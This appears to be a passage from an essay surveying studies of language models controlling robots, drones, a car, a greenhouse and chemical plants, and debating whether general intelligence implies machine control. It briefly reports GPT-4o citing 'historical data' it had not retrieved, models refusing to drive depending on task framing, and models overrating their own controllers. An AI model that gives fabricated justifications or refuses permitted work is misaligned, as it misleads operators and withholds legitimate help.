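One of the broadest tests is *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026). The researchers connected twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba to simulated machines. The simplest were a pendulum to balance, a hopping robot and a new pinball game in which flippers have to keep a ball in the air. Another was a robot arm fixed in place in a kitchen. The most complicated were the four-legged Unitree Go2, which has 12 joints, and the humanoid Unitree G1, which has 29. The researchers also did some informal runs with a real Go2.

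They used four interfaces, which test different abilities:

| What the model does | What then runs the machine | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses forces or small movements, one step at a time | The model itself | Direct control |
| Writes a Python program | The program | Controller design |
| Sets the rewards and training for a neural network | The network | Controller design |
| Gives commands to a pretrained policy, or corrects it | The policy | Supervision |

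Berman and colleagues put the results from almost all the tasks on a common scale and averaged them for each model. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest average, at 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview the highest, at 0.389. These averages don't show how much a model's performance depends on the interface. The same model may complete a task when it supervises a policy but fail when it has to move the joints.

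### Moving the joints

Newer models mostly did better on the simple machines, though few did so from the start. On the pendulum and the pinball game, nearly all the models did about equally badly on their first attempts, and the newer ones then did better by changing their approach after a failure. This is evidence that they can learn to operate a machine, but it doesn't show that they can operate one immediately.

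Most models got better results by writing a controller than by training one, which requires choosing a reward and waiting for the outcome. The pinball game was an exception. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy for it, despite doing relatively poorly with the other interfaces.

Legged robots were much harder. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance. When Opus 4.6 chose the motor forces directly, it could keep the robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed pose, although later versions of Opus were better at balancing it when it started upright.

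The arm doesn't need to balance, but the models still rarely completed tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, they received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper. Their success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and Mythos Preview had the highest.

A model could have this low success rate and still be moderately good at each part of the task. It has to find the object, reach it, line up the gripper, grasp the object and put it in the right place. If these five steps were independent, a success rate of 56% at each would give 5.5% overall, and 80% at each would give 33%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because a model can sometimes correct a mistake and try again. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but completed fewer tasks because it made more mistakes along the way.

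### Supervising a trained policy

The models did much better when a pretrained policy handled the movements. On the Go2, the model chose how fast the robot should walk forwards, walk sideways or turn, and the policy moved the legs. Berman and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 100 on eleven tasks, including finding an object, getting through a maze and returning to the start from memory. Mythos Preview scored 54 with its best settings and Opus 4.6 about 40.

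The arm tests used MolmoAct, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the general-purpose model could accept, change or replace it. All the models completed far more of the 40 standard tasks this way than by direct control, but substantially fewer than MolmoAct completed alone. Accepting every proposal would have matched MolmoAct's result, so the models' interventions lowered performance. Even Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because it overrode good proposals too often.

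Intervening is more useful when the policy fails. Berman and colleagues created three new tasks in familiar scenes that MolmoAct could not complete by itself. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted its proposals about as often as before, so they apparently couldn't tell when it was failing. Opus 4.5 and later versions accepted fewer. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share of these tasks.

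Mythos Preview's readiness to intervene, which hurt it on the familiar tasks, may therefore have helped it on the new ones. But each model had only 36 trials on the new tasks, so one success changes its success rate by almost 3 percentage points.

### Why the researchers paused the simulator

A real legged robot that loses its balance continues to fall while a model decides what to do. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling one directly in real time would take about 83 decisions a second. Current models make about 0.2 to 0.4 when they don't reason first, so they would have to be 200 to 400 times faster. The researchers paused the simulator between decisions when models controlled the simple machines or the legged robots directly, to find out what a faster model could do.

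The delay limit for human operators also applies to general-purpose AI models. If a model takes 2.5 seconds per decision, proportional feedback can stabilize the simplest unstable plant only if the plant's growth rate is below 0.4 per second. At 5 seconds per decision, the limit falls to 0.2 per second.

The actual limit is lower if the model makes one decision at a time and holds each command until the next is ready. Suppose that, without correction, an error grows by a factor of *a* during one decision. By the time a correction starts to act, the reading behind it is already one decision old:

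next error = a × error now − k × error one decision ago

The correction strength, *k*, must be more than *a* − 1 to stop the error from growing and less than 1 to prevent growing swings. *k* can meet both conditions only if *a* is less than 2, which means the error must take longer to double than the model takes to decide.

| Time per decision | Highest growth rate with smooth, delayed corrections | Highest growth rate with held commands |
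|---|---|---|
| 0.012 seconds (83 a second) | 83 per second | 58 per second |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 5 seconds | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 15 seconds | 0.067 | 0.046 |
| 60 seconds | 0.017 | 0.012 |

The last two rows are realistic for a model that reasons before it acts, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn at a high reasoning setting.

A standing humanoid is far beyond these limits. If its centre of mass is about 70 centimetres above the ground, it tips over roughly like an upside-down pendulum, and any lean grows at a rate of √(9.8 ÷ 0.7), or about 3.7 per second. This is at least nine times too fast for a model that takes 2.5 seconds to respond.

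A model that knew the robot's dynamics and remembered its own commands could try to predict the error instead, and then the limit wouldn't apply. But it couldn't predict a disturbance that happened while it was deciding. In 2.5 seconds, a lean of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to more than half a metre, and the robot would have fallen.

A language model can learn to stabilise an unstable system if it is trained for the task and time is not a constraint. In January 2025, Zucchelli, Wu and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers*, further trained Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to control a simulated weight on a spring, with negative damping that made its swings grow. The model read the position and velocity as text and replied with a force for every 0.05 seconds of simulated time. It did 12 times worse than the optimal controller, on a measure that combines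 error and effort, after training on one example of optimal control, but matched that controller after training on 30.

However, the optimal rule for this spring only multiplies each reading by a fixed number and adds the results, so a simple program could do the same job. The test also doesn't show that Llama-2 could write its answers fast enough to control a real spring.

### Greenhouses, crops and chemical plants

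A model's thinking time matters much less if the system it controls changes slowly and settles by itself. In *Large Language Models for Control* (November 2025), Rasheed, Ravik and San used GPT-4o to run a real miniature greenhouse, half a metre wide, with a 100-watt heater and a fan. They gave the model the target, inside and outside temperatures, and it chose a heater setting and whether to turn on the fan. The temperature changed slowly enough that they recorded it only once a minute when collecting data, so a delay of a few seconds while the model thought should have done little harm.

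GPT-4o could follow a changing target temperature without examples or training for the task. It was most accurate when it could look up records of earlier runs or test settings on a neural network that predicted the temperature, but it was nearly as accurate without either. It also changed its behaviour when the researchers asked it to use the fan less, whereas an engineer would normally have to adjust a conventional controller. A household thermostat can also keep a steady temperature, so GPT-4o's main advantage is that nobody had to tune it.

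Some of its explanations were wrong. In one case, it stopped before retrieving the records it needed, chose a setting anyway and cited "historical data". In another, the target was 30°C, and the neural network predicted 30.08°C at full heat and 28.93°C at 80%. According to Rasheed and colleagues' summary, the model wrongly took 80% to be closest to the target and chose it partly to avoid overshooting. Neither mistake matters much in a greenhouse, because the model can correct the setting after the next reading, but the same mistakes would be dangerous in an industrial plant that allows only one attempt.

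Growing crops is an even slower process. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (September 2026), Kaushik, Tan and Yu put agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna in charge of watering and fertilising simulated wheat for 241 days, with four calls to the model per simulated day. The agents had no training for the task, but they performed about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They outperformed it when the researchers changed the location, soil and weather. This is evidence that general knowledge can help a model adapt to a new system, at least if it has hours to make each decision.

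In chemical plants, ordinary controllers can make the fast corrections while a language model handles faults. *OperAItor* (2026) tests this arrangement on a simulated acetone plant with eight automatic control loops. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the test scenarios. With agents based on three small models, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, it stopped in 5 to 8. The agents also used statistical monitoring and a database of knowledge about the plant, so the improvement isn't due to the language models alone.

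In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had a language model make the continuous corrections too. They report that it performed about as well as a conventional process controller. But their system checked the model's proposals and returned invalid ones for revision, and they found this loop critical for handling nonlinear behaviour.

### Drones, a car and a cockpit

Flying and driving leave less time to think. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models on finding and approaching objects with a drone. At each step, the model received a camera image and could choose a point to fly towards, turn the drone, stop to think or declare that it had arrived. An ordinary controller kept the drone in the air.

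| Model | Seconds per decision | Success with a visible, stationary target | Success with a visible, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 | 87.5% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 57.5% | 40% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 | 62.5% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 55% | 62.5% |

These results are from simulation. Movement made the task harder only for the two slower models, and Park and colleagues attribute this to the models' delay. The explanation is plausible even though the outdoor targets moved at only 0.3 metres a second. A drone could fly up to 3 metres in each 2.5-second step. If it waited while the model decided, it would average at most 0.5 metres a second with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.77 with GPT-5. At those speeds, it would gain on a retreating target more than twice as fast with GPT-5 as with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

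Delay mattered more with real drones, partly because the video and command links were slow. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in all five attempts to approach a visible, stationary target but failed in all ten with a moving one. A small model, with about 2 billion parameters, which Park and colleagues trained on drone data, took 0.6 seconds per decision and succeeded in five of ten attempts with moving targets. It averaged 55% over all the real flights, compared with 45% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 30% for Claude Opus 5. The samples are small, but speed and relevant training seem to have mattered more than general ability in these flights.

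Also in September 2026, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler) tested four of the newest models on driving a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a car park. The models received images from the car's camera and set its steering and speed. The car could keep moving while they processed the images, and at 5 kilometres an hour a car travels 3.5 metres in 2.5 seconds. Each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got more than halfway.

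Astra's success shows that a general-purpose model can steer a real car at low speed, but one completed course is weak evidence of reliability. Two of the four models improved considerably between attempts, so some failures may have come from a lack of practice. Ramabadran and colleagues also found that a model might refuse to drive depending on how they described the task and presented the readings, so a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have driven.

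The best evidence on aircraft covers emergency procedures rather than flying. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) tested twelve models on emergencies in a simulated cockpit, such as restarting the engine of a Cessna 172S. The model read the instruments and set switches and valves while an imaginary human pilot flew the aircraft. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the procedure without breaking a safety rule in 72.6% of runs. It succeeded in all three of its runs on only 53.4% of the tasks.

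The simulated aircraft changed only when the model acted, so speed had little to do with these failures. In two thirds of the failed runs, the models achieved the essential outcome, such as a running engine, but left other steps undone. They also skipped steps they had completed in other runs of the same task. Some mistakes came from reasoning that was sensible in general but contradicted the handbook for that aircraft. However, Yuan and colleagues didn't give the models the emergency checklists that a human crew could consult.

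Good evidence on continuous flying is harder to find. An informal blog post, *Claude Takes the Controls* (April 2026), describes Claude flying a Cessna in the X-Plane 12 simulator by writing and changing Python code during the flight. Delay was one of its main problems. After some crashes, Claude managed a stable cruise and began an approach to land.

### Which failures are failures of intelligence?

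The slow responses are mostly due to the connection between model and machine. The same model on faster hardware would make the same choices sooner, and pausing the simulator has a similar effect. But the models failed to stand the humanoid up even with the simulator paused, so speed can't be the only obstacle. Better decisions may also take longer. Mythos Preview scored 40 for steering the Go2 at a low reasoning setting and 54 at the highest, although extra reasoning made little difference to most other models and sometimes made them worse.

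Failures of perception are harder to classify. Berman and colleagues let the models move a cursor over the image from the gripper's camera to learn which object was there and how far away it was. On ten of the arm tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. A compass reading helped every model they tested with the Go2. In these cases, the models did better once they had the right information, so part of the failure came from their connection to the machines.

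However, a person can usually judge from a picture which object is closer, so the cursor makes up for an ability the models lack, as well as improving the connection. Adding a depth map to the picture made little difference, although the map contains similar information.

Sometimes a model saw an object and drew the wrong conclusion. While steering the real Go2, Opus 4.6 noticed a small bin, decided the robot would pass it safely because the bin was left of the image's centre mark, and walked the robot into it. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, also from 2026, Claude Fable 5 built such an inaccurate 3D model of an office that it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew its drone into the wall. These errors involve judgment as well as vision, so they are more directly relevant to intelligence than purely visual errors.

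Memory failures do too. No model managed to walk the real Go2 once around an office corridor, mainly because the models misread what they saw or lost track of which turns they had made. In another test, Berman and colleagues deleted most of the earlier conversation while the models were controlling the arm. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, so most models had evidently made little use of their earlier experience. An engineer could add a map or a position sensor, but people expect an intelligent agent to keep track of where it has been.

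The models showed a similar limit in planning. They had to study a map of an L-shaped hallway and write out every movement command in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, but on a longer course neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after 20 practice runs. They seem to have learned a particular sequence of commands rather than a general method for turning a map into movements. The camera and the delay did not contribute to this failure, so it is among the clearest evidence of a limit in the models themselves.

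The failures at moving individual joints are weaker evidence about intelligence than they seem. Berman and colleagues compared the models only with each other, not with people. A person who had to type in 29 joint forces for every fraction of a second would probably let the humanoid fall too, even if the simulator paused while they typed, because people don't consciously choose these forces when they stand up.

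People have an advantage when they can use a joystick. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), people with no robotics expertise learned to nudge a beach ball home with a robot dog by watching the ball and correcting its path. Opus 4.7 wrote a program that got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the nudges well enough to bring the ball home. The programs written by the human participants also failed to do this.

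## Is it enough to design or supervise controllers?

A controller can react faster than whoever designed it. An intelligent agent may therefore not need fast reflexes, because it can build something that has them. People did this when they fitted governors to steam engines and autopilots to aircraft. An indirect version of the claim is then that general intelligence brings control of machines because it brings the ability to design or supervise controllers.

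Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue for something close to this when they credit versatile minds with the machines that let people outfly falcons and outdive whales. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they compare two people who move to a new town, Alice, who memorises the routes she needs, and Beth, who studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere, and what she learned would help her design the streets of another town.

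Diving deeper than a whale is a better example of design than of control. In 1960, two men reached the deepest known point of the ocean in the *Trieste*, which sank because it was heavy and rose again by dropping iron shot. The hard part was building a hull that could withstand the pressure. Aircraft do need skilful control, but they first flew faster than 240 miles an hour in 1923, twenty years after the Wrights' first powered flight, and many people had crashed by then. So people needed more than versatile minds.

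### Designing a cruise control

Designing a controller usually involves modelling the plant, choosing a control law, tuning it, testing it, deploying it and monitoring it. A student exercise in Kevian, Syed and colleagues (2024), *Capabilities of Large Language Models in Control Engineering*, can illustrate all six steps. The task is to hold a car at 29 metres a second, about 65 miles an hour. The model of the car is

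2085 × rate of change of speed = 40 × throttle + 108.4 − 23.2 × speed − pull of gravity on a hill

On a level road, a throttle setting of 14.11 holds the car at 29 metres a second, because 40 × 14.11 + 108.4 equals 23.2 × 29.

The exercise gives these numbers, but in practice an engineer has to measure them on the car, for example by weighing it and recording how quickly it slows when it coasts. This requires instruments, a level road and the owner's permission. Some methods calculate the controller's settings directly from a batch of recorded inputs and outputs, without a model, as *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) explains, but somebody still has to run the physical system to record the batch.

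The exercise also supplies the control law:

throttle = 14.11 + Kp × error + Ki × running total of the error

The control law includes the running total because a long hill is a steady disturbance, like the hose at the water tank. A designer has to know what disturbances the machine will meet to choose a control law.

The student only has to do the tuning, which means choosing Kp and Ki. The car should recover from a change of slope in about ten seconds, without swinging above and below the target speed. Combining the two equations gives

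2085s² + (23.2 + 40Kp)s + 40Ki = 0

The roots of this equation determine how an error dies away. If both are −ω, the car is just at the point where it returns to the target without swinging, and it has almost recovered after 4.75 ÷ ω seconds. For ten seconds, ω has to be 0.475, which gives

Ki = 2085 × 0.475² ÷ 40 = 11.76

Kp = (2 × 2085 × 0.475 − 23.2) ÷ 40 = 48.94

Testing can reveal requirements that nobody wrote down. If the driver raises the target by 4 metres a second, the equations predict that this car will overshoot by about half a metre a second, because the running total grows while the car is still speeding up. A trailer that doubles the mass would also make the speed swing slightly after each change of slope. A designer can find both problems in a simulation, but only a road test can reveal that the model is wrong. Road tests take time and require a place where the car can fail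 safely.

To deploy the controller, the designer needs access to the throttle, which has limits that the exercise leaves out. Holding the speed on a 5% slope takes about 26 extra units of throttle, but this controller commands almost 200 when the error is 4 metres a second. If the engine can't supply that much, windup makes the overshoot worse. After deployment, somebody has to notice when a speed sensor fails or the car no longer behaves like the model.

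AI systems for control design often cover only part of this work. *AI Control Scientist* (2026), for example, assigns modelling, design and tuning to separate language-model agents, then checks the result in simulation.

### Controllers written by AI models

In early 2024, Kevian and colleagues gave the cruise control exercise to three models. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra listed the steps without choosing any gains. Claude 3 Opus chose a Kp of 48.1 and a Ki of 10.4, close to the standard answer despite an arithmetic error. When the researchers also required overshoot below 1%, Claude met that limit only after a hint about the cause, with a Kp of 200 and a Ki of 5.

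Those last gains have a drawback, because the model reduced the overshoot by making the car slower to finish recovering from a hill. According to the car's equation, on a 5% slope the car would lose at most 0.12 metres a second, compared with 0.38 for the standard answer. But after ten seconds it would still be 0.10 metres a second too slow, compared with 0.04 for the standard answer.

Claude 3 Opus solved 58.5% of the full set of 147 student problems, GPT-4 45.6% and Gemini 34.0%. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider these problems too simple to separate current models well. Their paper, *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design*, instead uses 132 simulated systems, which have up to six moving parts and in some cases change over time. For each system, the models received its equations and a code template, and had three attempts,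 with simulation results after each. GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.8% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 58.0% and Qwen3.5 50.0%.

The standard was lenient about overshoot. A controller had to end within 2% of the target, but it could first overshoot by up to 100%, which would wreck many machines. The models also didn't have to find the equations themselves. The failures are still evidence about engineering judgment. On systems with four or more moving parts, Qwen's controllers almost never became unstable, but about two thirds ended too far from the target because their corrections were too weak. GPT-5.5 used much stronger corrections and almost always capped the output.

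Tuning a controller may not require much general intelligence. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 599 examples of GPT-5.5 tuning simpler systems. The model then tuned a controller for a real robot arm powered by an artificial muscle, and the arm reached its target in all three trials.

A model can also design a controller without the equations if it can experiment. Carvalho and Nolfi (2025), in *Sensory-Motor Control with Large Language Models via Iterative Policy Refinement*, described simulated machines to language models in words and deliberately left out details such as the length of a pole. Each model proposed a strategy, turned it into if-then rules and wrote these as a Python program. The researchers ran the program, returned its score and the last 20 steps of sensor readings and actions, and asked for a better version. They repeated this 50 to 500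 times, depending on the task.

In one run, Qwen2.5 had to write a program to balance a pole on a cart. Its first program contained sensible rules about the pole and the cart, but their order meant that only the rules about the pole's angle ever took effect, and it scored about 50 out of 500. The fourth program gave priority to how fast the pole was turning and scored 500. Pilots similarly have to learn to pay attention to how fast something is moving when a stick sets its acceleration.

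The table gives average scores for GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on five other tasks. Higher scores are better, and the last column gives typical scores for reinforcement learning.

| Task | First program | Best program | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a two-part arm | −500 | −77 | −138 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −1,725 | −190 | −263 |
| Balance a pole on a cart (a second simulator) | 12 | 739 | 950 |
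| Drive a weak car up a hill, continuous throttle | −100 | 95 | 90 |
| Same car, with only three commands | −200 | −112 | −110 |

The comparison slightly favors the language model, because its column uses the best of many programs, some of which will have scored well by luck. But the improvement over the first programs is far too large to be luck. When Carvalho and Nolfi withheld all records of earlier attempts on the pendulum, performance collapsed, so the model depended heavily on data from the machine. It also depended on being allowed to fail. Testing fifty programs ten times each takes 500 runs, which are easy to do in a simulator but would be unacceptable with a real aircraft.

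*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test in November. Three Claude models each had an hour per session to write a controller, which the researchers then tested in simulated conditions the model had not seen. The models passed in 215 of 330 sessions, and nearly always on plants with a well-known textbook solution.

Legged robots were harder. A controller had to move the robot a minimum distance and earn at least 90% of the reward earned by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The models succeeded in one of nine sessions with a one-legged hopper, three of nine with a two-legged walker, and three of nine with a humanoid. All three successful humanoid controllers failed when the researchers made the motors 20% weaker. When the task required the robot to cope with weaker motors and other changes, two of nine sessions produced a controller that did. A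 designer who doesn't know what might go wrong with a machine may not think to include such a requirement.

The models often misjudged their own work. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the controller had passed the five test runs that the model could see. Five successes are weak evidence, because a controller that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of passing five runs in a row. The researchers used 40 runs, and a controller that passes them all probably fails less than about 7% of the time.

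Models did much better when they started from an existing design. Only two of ten sessions produced a fast humanoid controller from scratch, but seven of nine produced one when the model started with a controller that already worked at lower speeds. Human engineers benefit from earlier designs in the same way. All the legged-robot controllers belonged to known families, so they are better evidence that the models can apply engineering knowledge than that they can invent new methods.

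In all these tests, people chose the requirements and built the simulator. This fits the survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), which presents language models as extending control engineers' abilities rather than replacing them. But the survey describes current practice and doesn't prove that a model could never do those tasks too.

### What automation leaves to the supervisor

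An agent that can't design a good controller may still be able to supervise one. In supervisory control, as the engineer Thomas Sheridan defined it, the supervisor gives occasional instructions while a computer runs the control loop. Communication delays between the supervisor and the machine matter much less because the fast corrections take place at the machine. Engineers on Earth can direct a Mars rover even though signals take minutes to arrive, because the rover's own computers control its wheels.

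The difficulty comes when the automatic controller fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge analysed this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits. She observed that designers may want to eliminate the operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator whatever tasks they can't work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

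Taking over from an automatic system requires practice, which operators don't get while the system controls the process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so the job requires more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

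Monitoring a controller is also hard. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't concentrate effectively for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator will struggle to judge those decisions.

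Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on simulators. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She argued that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable. Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

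### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. According to the official French investigation, BEA's *Final Report* (2012), ice crystals obstructed the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called *alternate law*, which in this case no longer prevented a stall, where the wings don't produce enough lift. The copilot who took over raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

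Unlike the crew of Flight 232, this crew still had their normal flight controls. Holding a normal nose angle and engine power would have kept the A330 flying until the speed readings recovered, which took about a minute. The BEA found that the crew destabilised the flight path with their inputs, never connected the missing speed readings with the procedure for that problem, and were late to notice how far the aircraft had departed from its path.

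Much of this resembles what Bainbridge described 26 years earlier. Autopilots do nearly all the flying at cruising altitude, and neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at that altitude with unreliable speed readings. They had to take over when the instruments were misleading and the aircraft handled differently from usual. The captain returned about a minute and a half later and had to work out what was happening without having seen how it began.

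A lack of practice doesn't explain everything. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it. It could start again when the copilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring the problem back. Other crews had lost their speed readings to ice but kept control, so the accident is an example of Bainbridge's difficulty but is weak evidence of how often it leads to disaster.

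### Would an AI supervisor have the same difficulty?

Some of the difficulty of supervising a controller comes from human psychology. Software doesn't get bored after half an hour, and a model whose parameters stay fixed doesn't lose skill through disuse. It can also read an hour of records when it takes over, although many models have made poor use of such records when controlling robots.

But a model has to acquire a skill before it can keep it. Bainbridge warned that operators who learn about a plant only in a classroom will probably not understand much of it, because they have never used the knowledge and seen the results. A language model may be in a similar position if its knowledge of a particular plant comes mainly from text. In Carvalho and Nolfi's experiments, the model's first programs were weak but improved once it received feedback on how the machine responded, which suggests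 that the warning applies at least partly to AI. An AI can practise on a simulator far more than a person can, but neither can practise for faults that nobody has imagined.

An automatic controller can also hide a fault from any supervisor, human or AI. Suppose a controller keeps the water tank's level constant while households draw 0.5 cubic metres a minute, and its valve can let in at most 0.8. A leak starts, and every hour it grows by 0.01 cubic metres a minute. The controller opens the valve further to compensate, so the level stays constant for 30 hours. By then the valve is fully open, and the level starts to fall. A supervisor who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until then, but one who also watches the valve could notice the leak on the first day. An AI can compare many such readings at once, so it may have an advantage if engineers have installed the sensors.

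A supervising model's slowness is a greater problem when it has to take over from a controller. A model that needs several seconds per decision can run a greenhouse, but not an X-29 aircraft whose flight computers have failed. Shutting the machine down is often a good alternative, but not for an aircraft in flight. The supervisor could instead prepare backup controllers in advance and switch to one of them, so it doesn't have to control the machine itself.

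Switching between controllers has its own risks. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) distinguishes five levels of authority for an AI in a control loop, from running a fixed rule to redesigning the controller and its goals during operation. Once the AI can change the controller, its decisions become part of the system's dynamics. Adjustments, switches and delays that are harmless separately can together make the system unstable.

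A simple example shows how. Suppose a machine has two errors, A and B, and the supervisor can choose between two controllers:

- With the first, the next A is twice the present B, and the next B is zero.
- With the second, the next B is twice the present A, and the next A is zero.

Either controller removes both errors within two steps if the supervisor leaves it alone. A supervisor with up-to-date readings can remove an error in one step by using the first controller when the error is in A and the second when it is in B. But suppose the readings are one step old, and an error of 1 has just moved from A to B. The supervisor still sees it in A and chooses the first controller, which turns it into an error of 2 in A. The supervisor now sees the error in B and chooses the second controller, and the error grows to 4, then to 8 as the supervisor keeps switching. Each choice would have been correct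 one step earlier. Keeping each controller for at least two steps would prevent this, but a supervisor who sees the error growing may be tempted to switch sooner.

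## Does the human record support the inference to any intelligent agent?

Today's AI models can run some machines and not others, which doesn't settle what a more intelligent agent could do. One reason to expect such an agent to control almost any machine is that people seem to. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. People have controlled a wide range of machines.
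3. They could do this because they are generally intelligent.
4. Therefore, any generally intelligent agent can control a similarly wide range of machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. Striking a match lights it, but only if the match is dry. Likewise, intelligence may have given people control only in combination with hands, eyes, teachers and convenient machines. For the argument to be valid, the third premise has to claim that intelligence was *enough*, meaning that people relied on nothing else that another intelligent agent might lack.

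### Are people generally intelligent?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects the premise that human intelligence is general. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". He also said on a podcast, quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, that people only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't remember and compare enough possible moves.

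Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains and AI foundation models (the large networks behind chatbots) are approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build 747s.

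LeCun and three colleagues responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. They even deny that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess, since writing a program that beats him is not particularly difficult. They accept that people are excellent at adapting, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address.

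It is unclear whether that range includes flying an airliner. If it does, the range is very wide, and Goldfeder and colleagues have conceded most of what the first premise needs. If it doesn't, people can adapt to tasks outside the range. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can't adapt to many such tasks "at a high level", but this concerns how well people do tasks, not how many they can learn. Carlsen loses to a computer at chess, but he still learned the game, and he could presumably have learned to drive a crane instead.

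The chess argument counts against universal control. It also counts against expecting a generalist to match the best specialist on every machine, as the pilots who couldn't land by throttle illustrate. But it doesn't rule out a general intelligence that can learn to run many machines adequately. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves propose a new goal for AI research, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning an AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do. Such an AI could learn to run every machine that people can run. However, they expect it to do so through specialised parts, and they argue that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry.

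One of their reasons is that an agent that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be decisive if the agent had to learn each task separately. But an agent can reuse part of what it learns, because allowing for a delay is much the same problem when controlling a water tank as when flying an airliner.

Hassabis's argument has a different weakness, which is that it assumes "enough time". Suppose that each command from the X-29's flight computer takes 1,000 steps of arithmetic, and that a person with pencil and paper needs ten seconds for each step. (These figures are invented.) She could work out a correct command in just under three hours, but the aircraft needed up to 40 commands a second. She could, however, use the same ability to design and test a flight computer before anyone took off. The 747 is also an achievement of design,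 and tens of thousands of people worked on it. Hassabis's argument therefore supports the claim that a general intelligence can in principle learn how a machine works and design a controller for it, but not that the same agent can operate the machine while it runs.

Being able to run any program, as a Turing machine can, is also different from finding the right one. A programmable calculator with unlimited memory could run any program without learning anything. Hassabis himself seems to expect more from general intelligence than the ability to run any program. About a month after he described foundation models as approximate Turing machines, he said at Davos in January that today's AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

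### What a universal learner would have to pay

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that a learner has to make assumptions about the problems it will meet. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that we can't answer this argument by saying that people learn these assumptions from experience.

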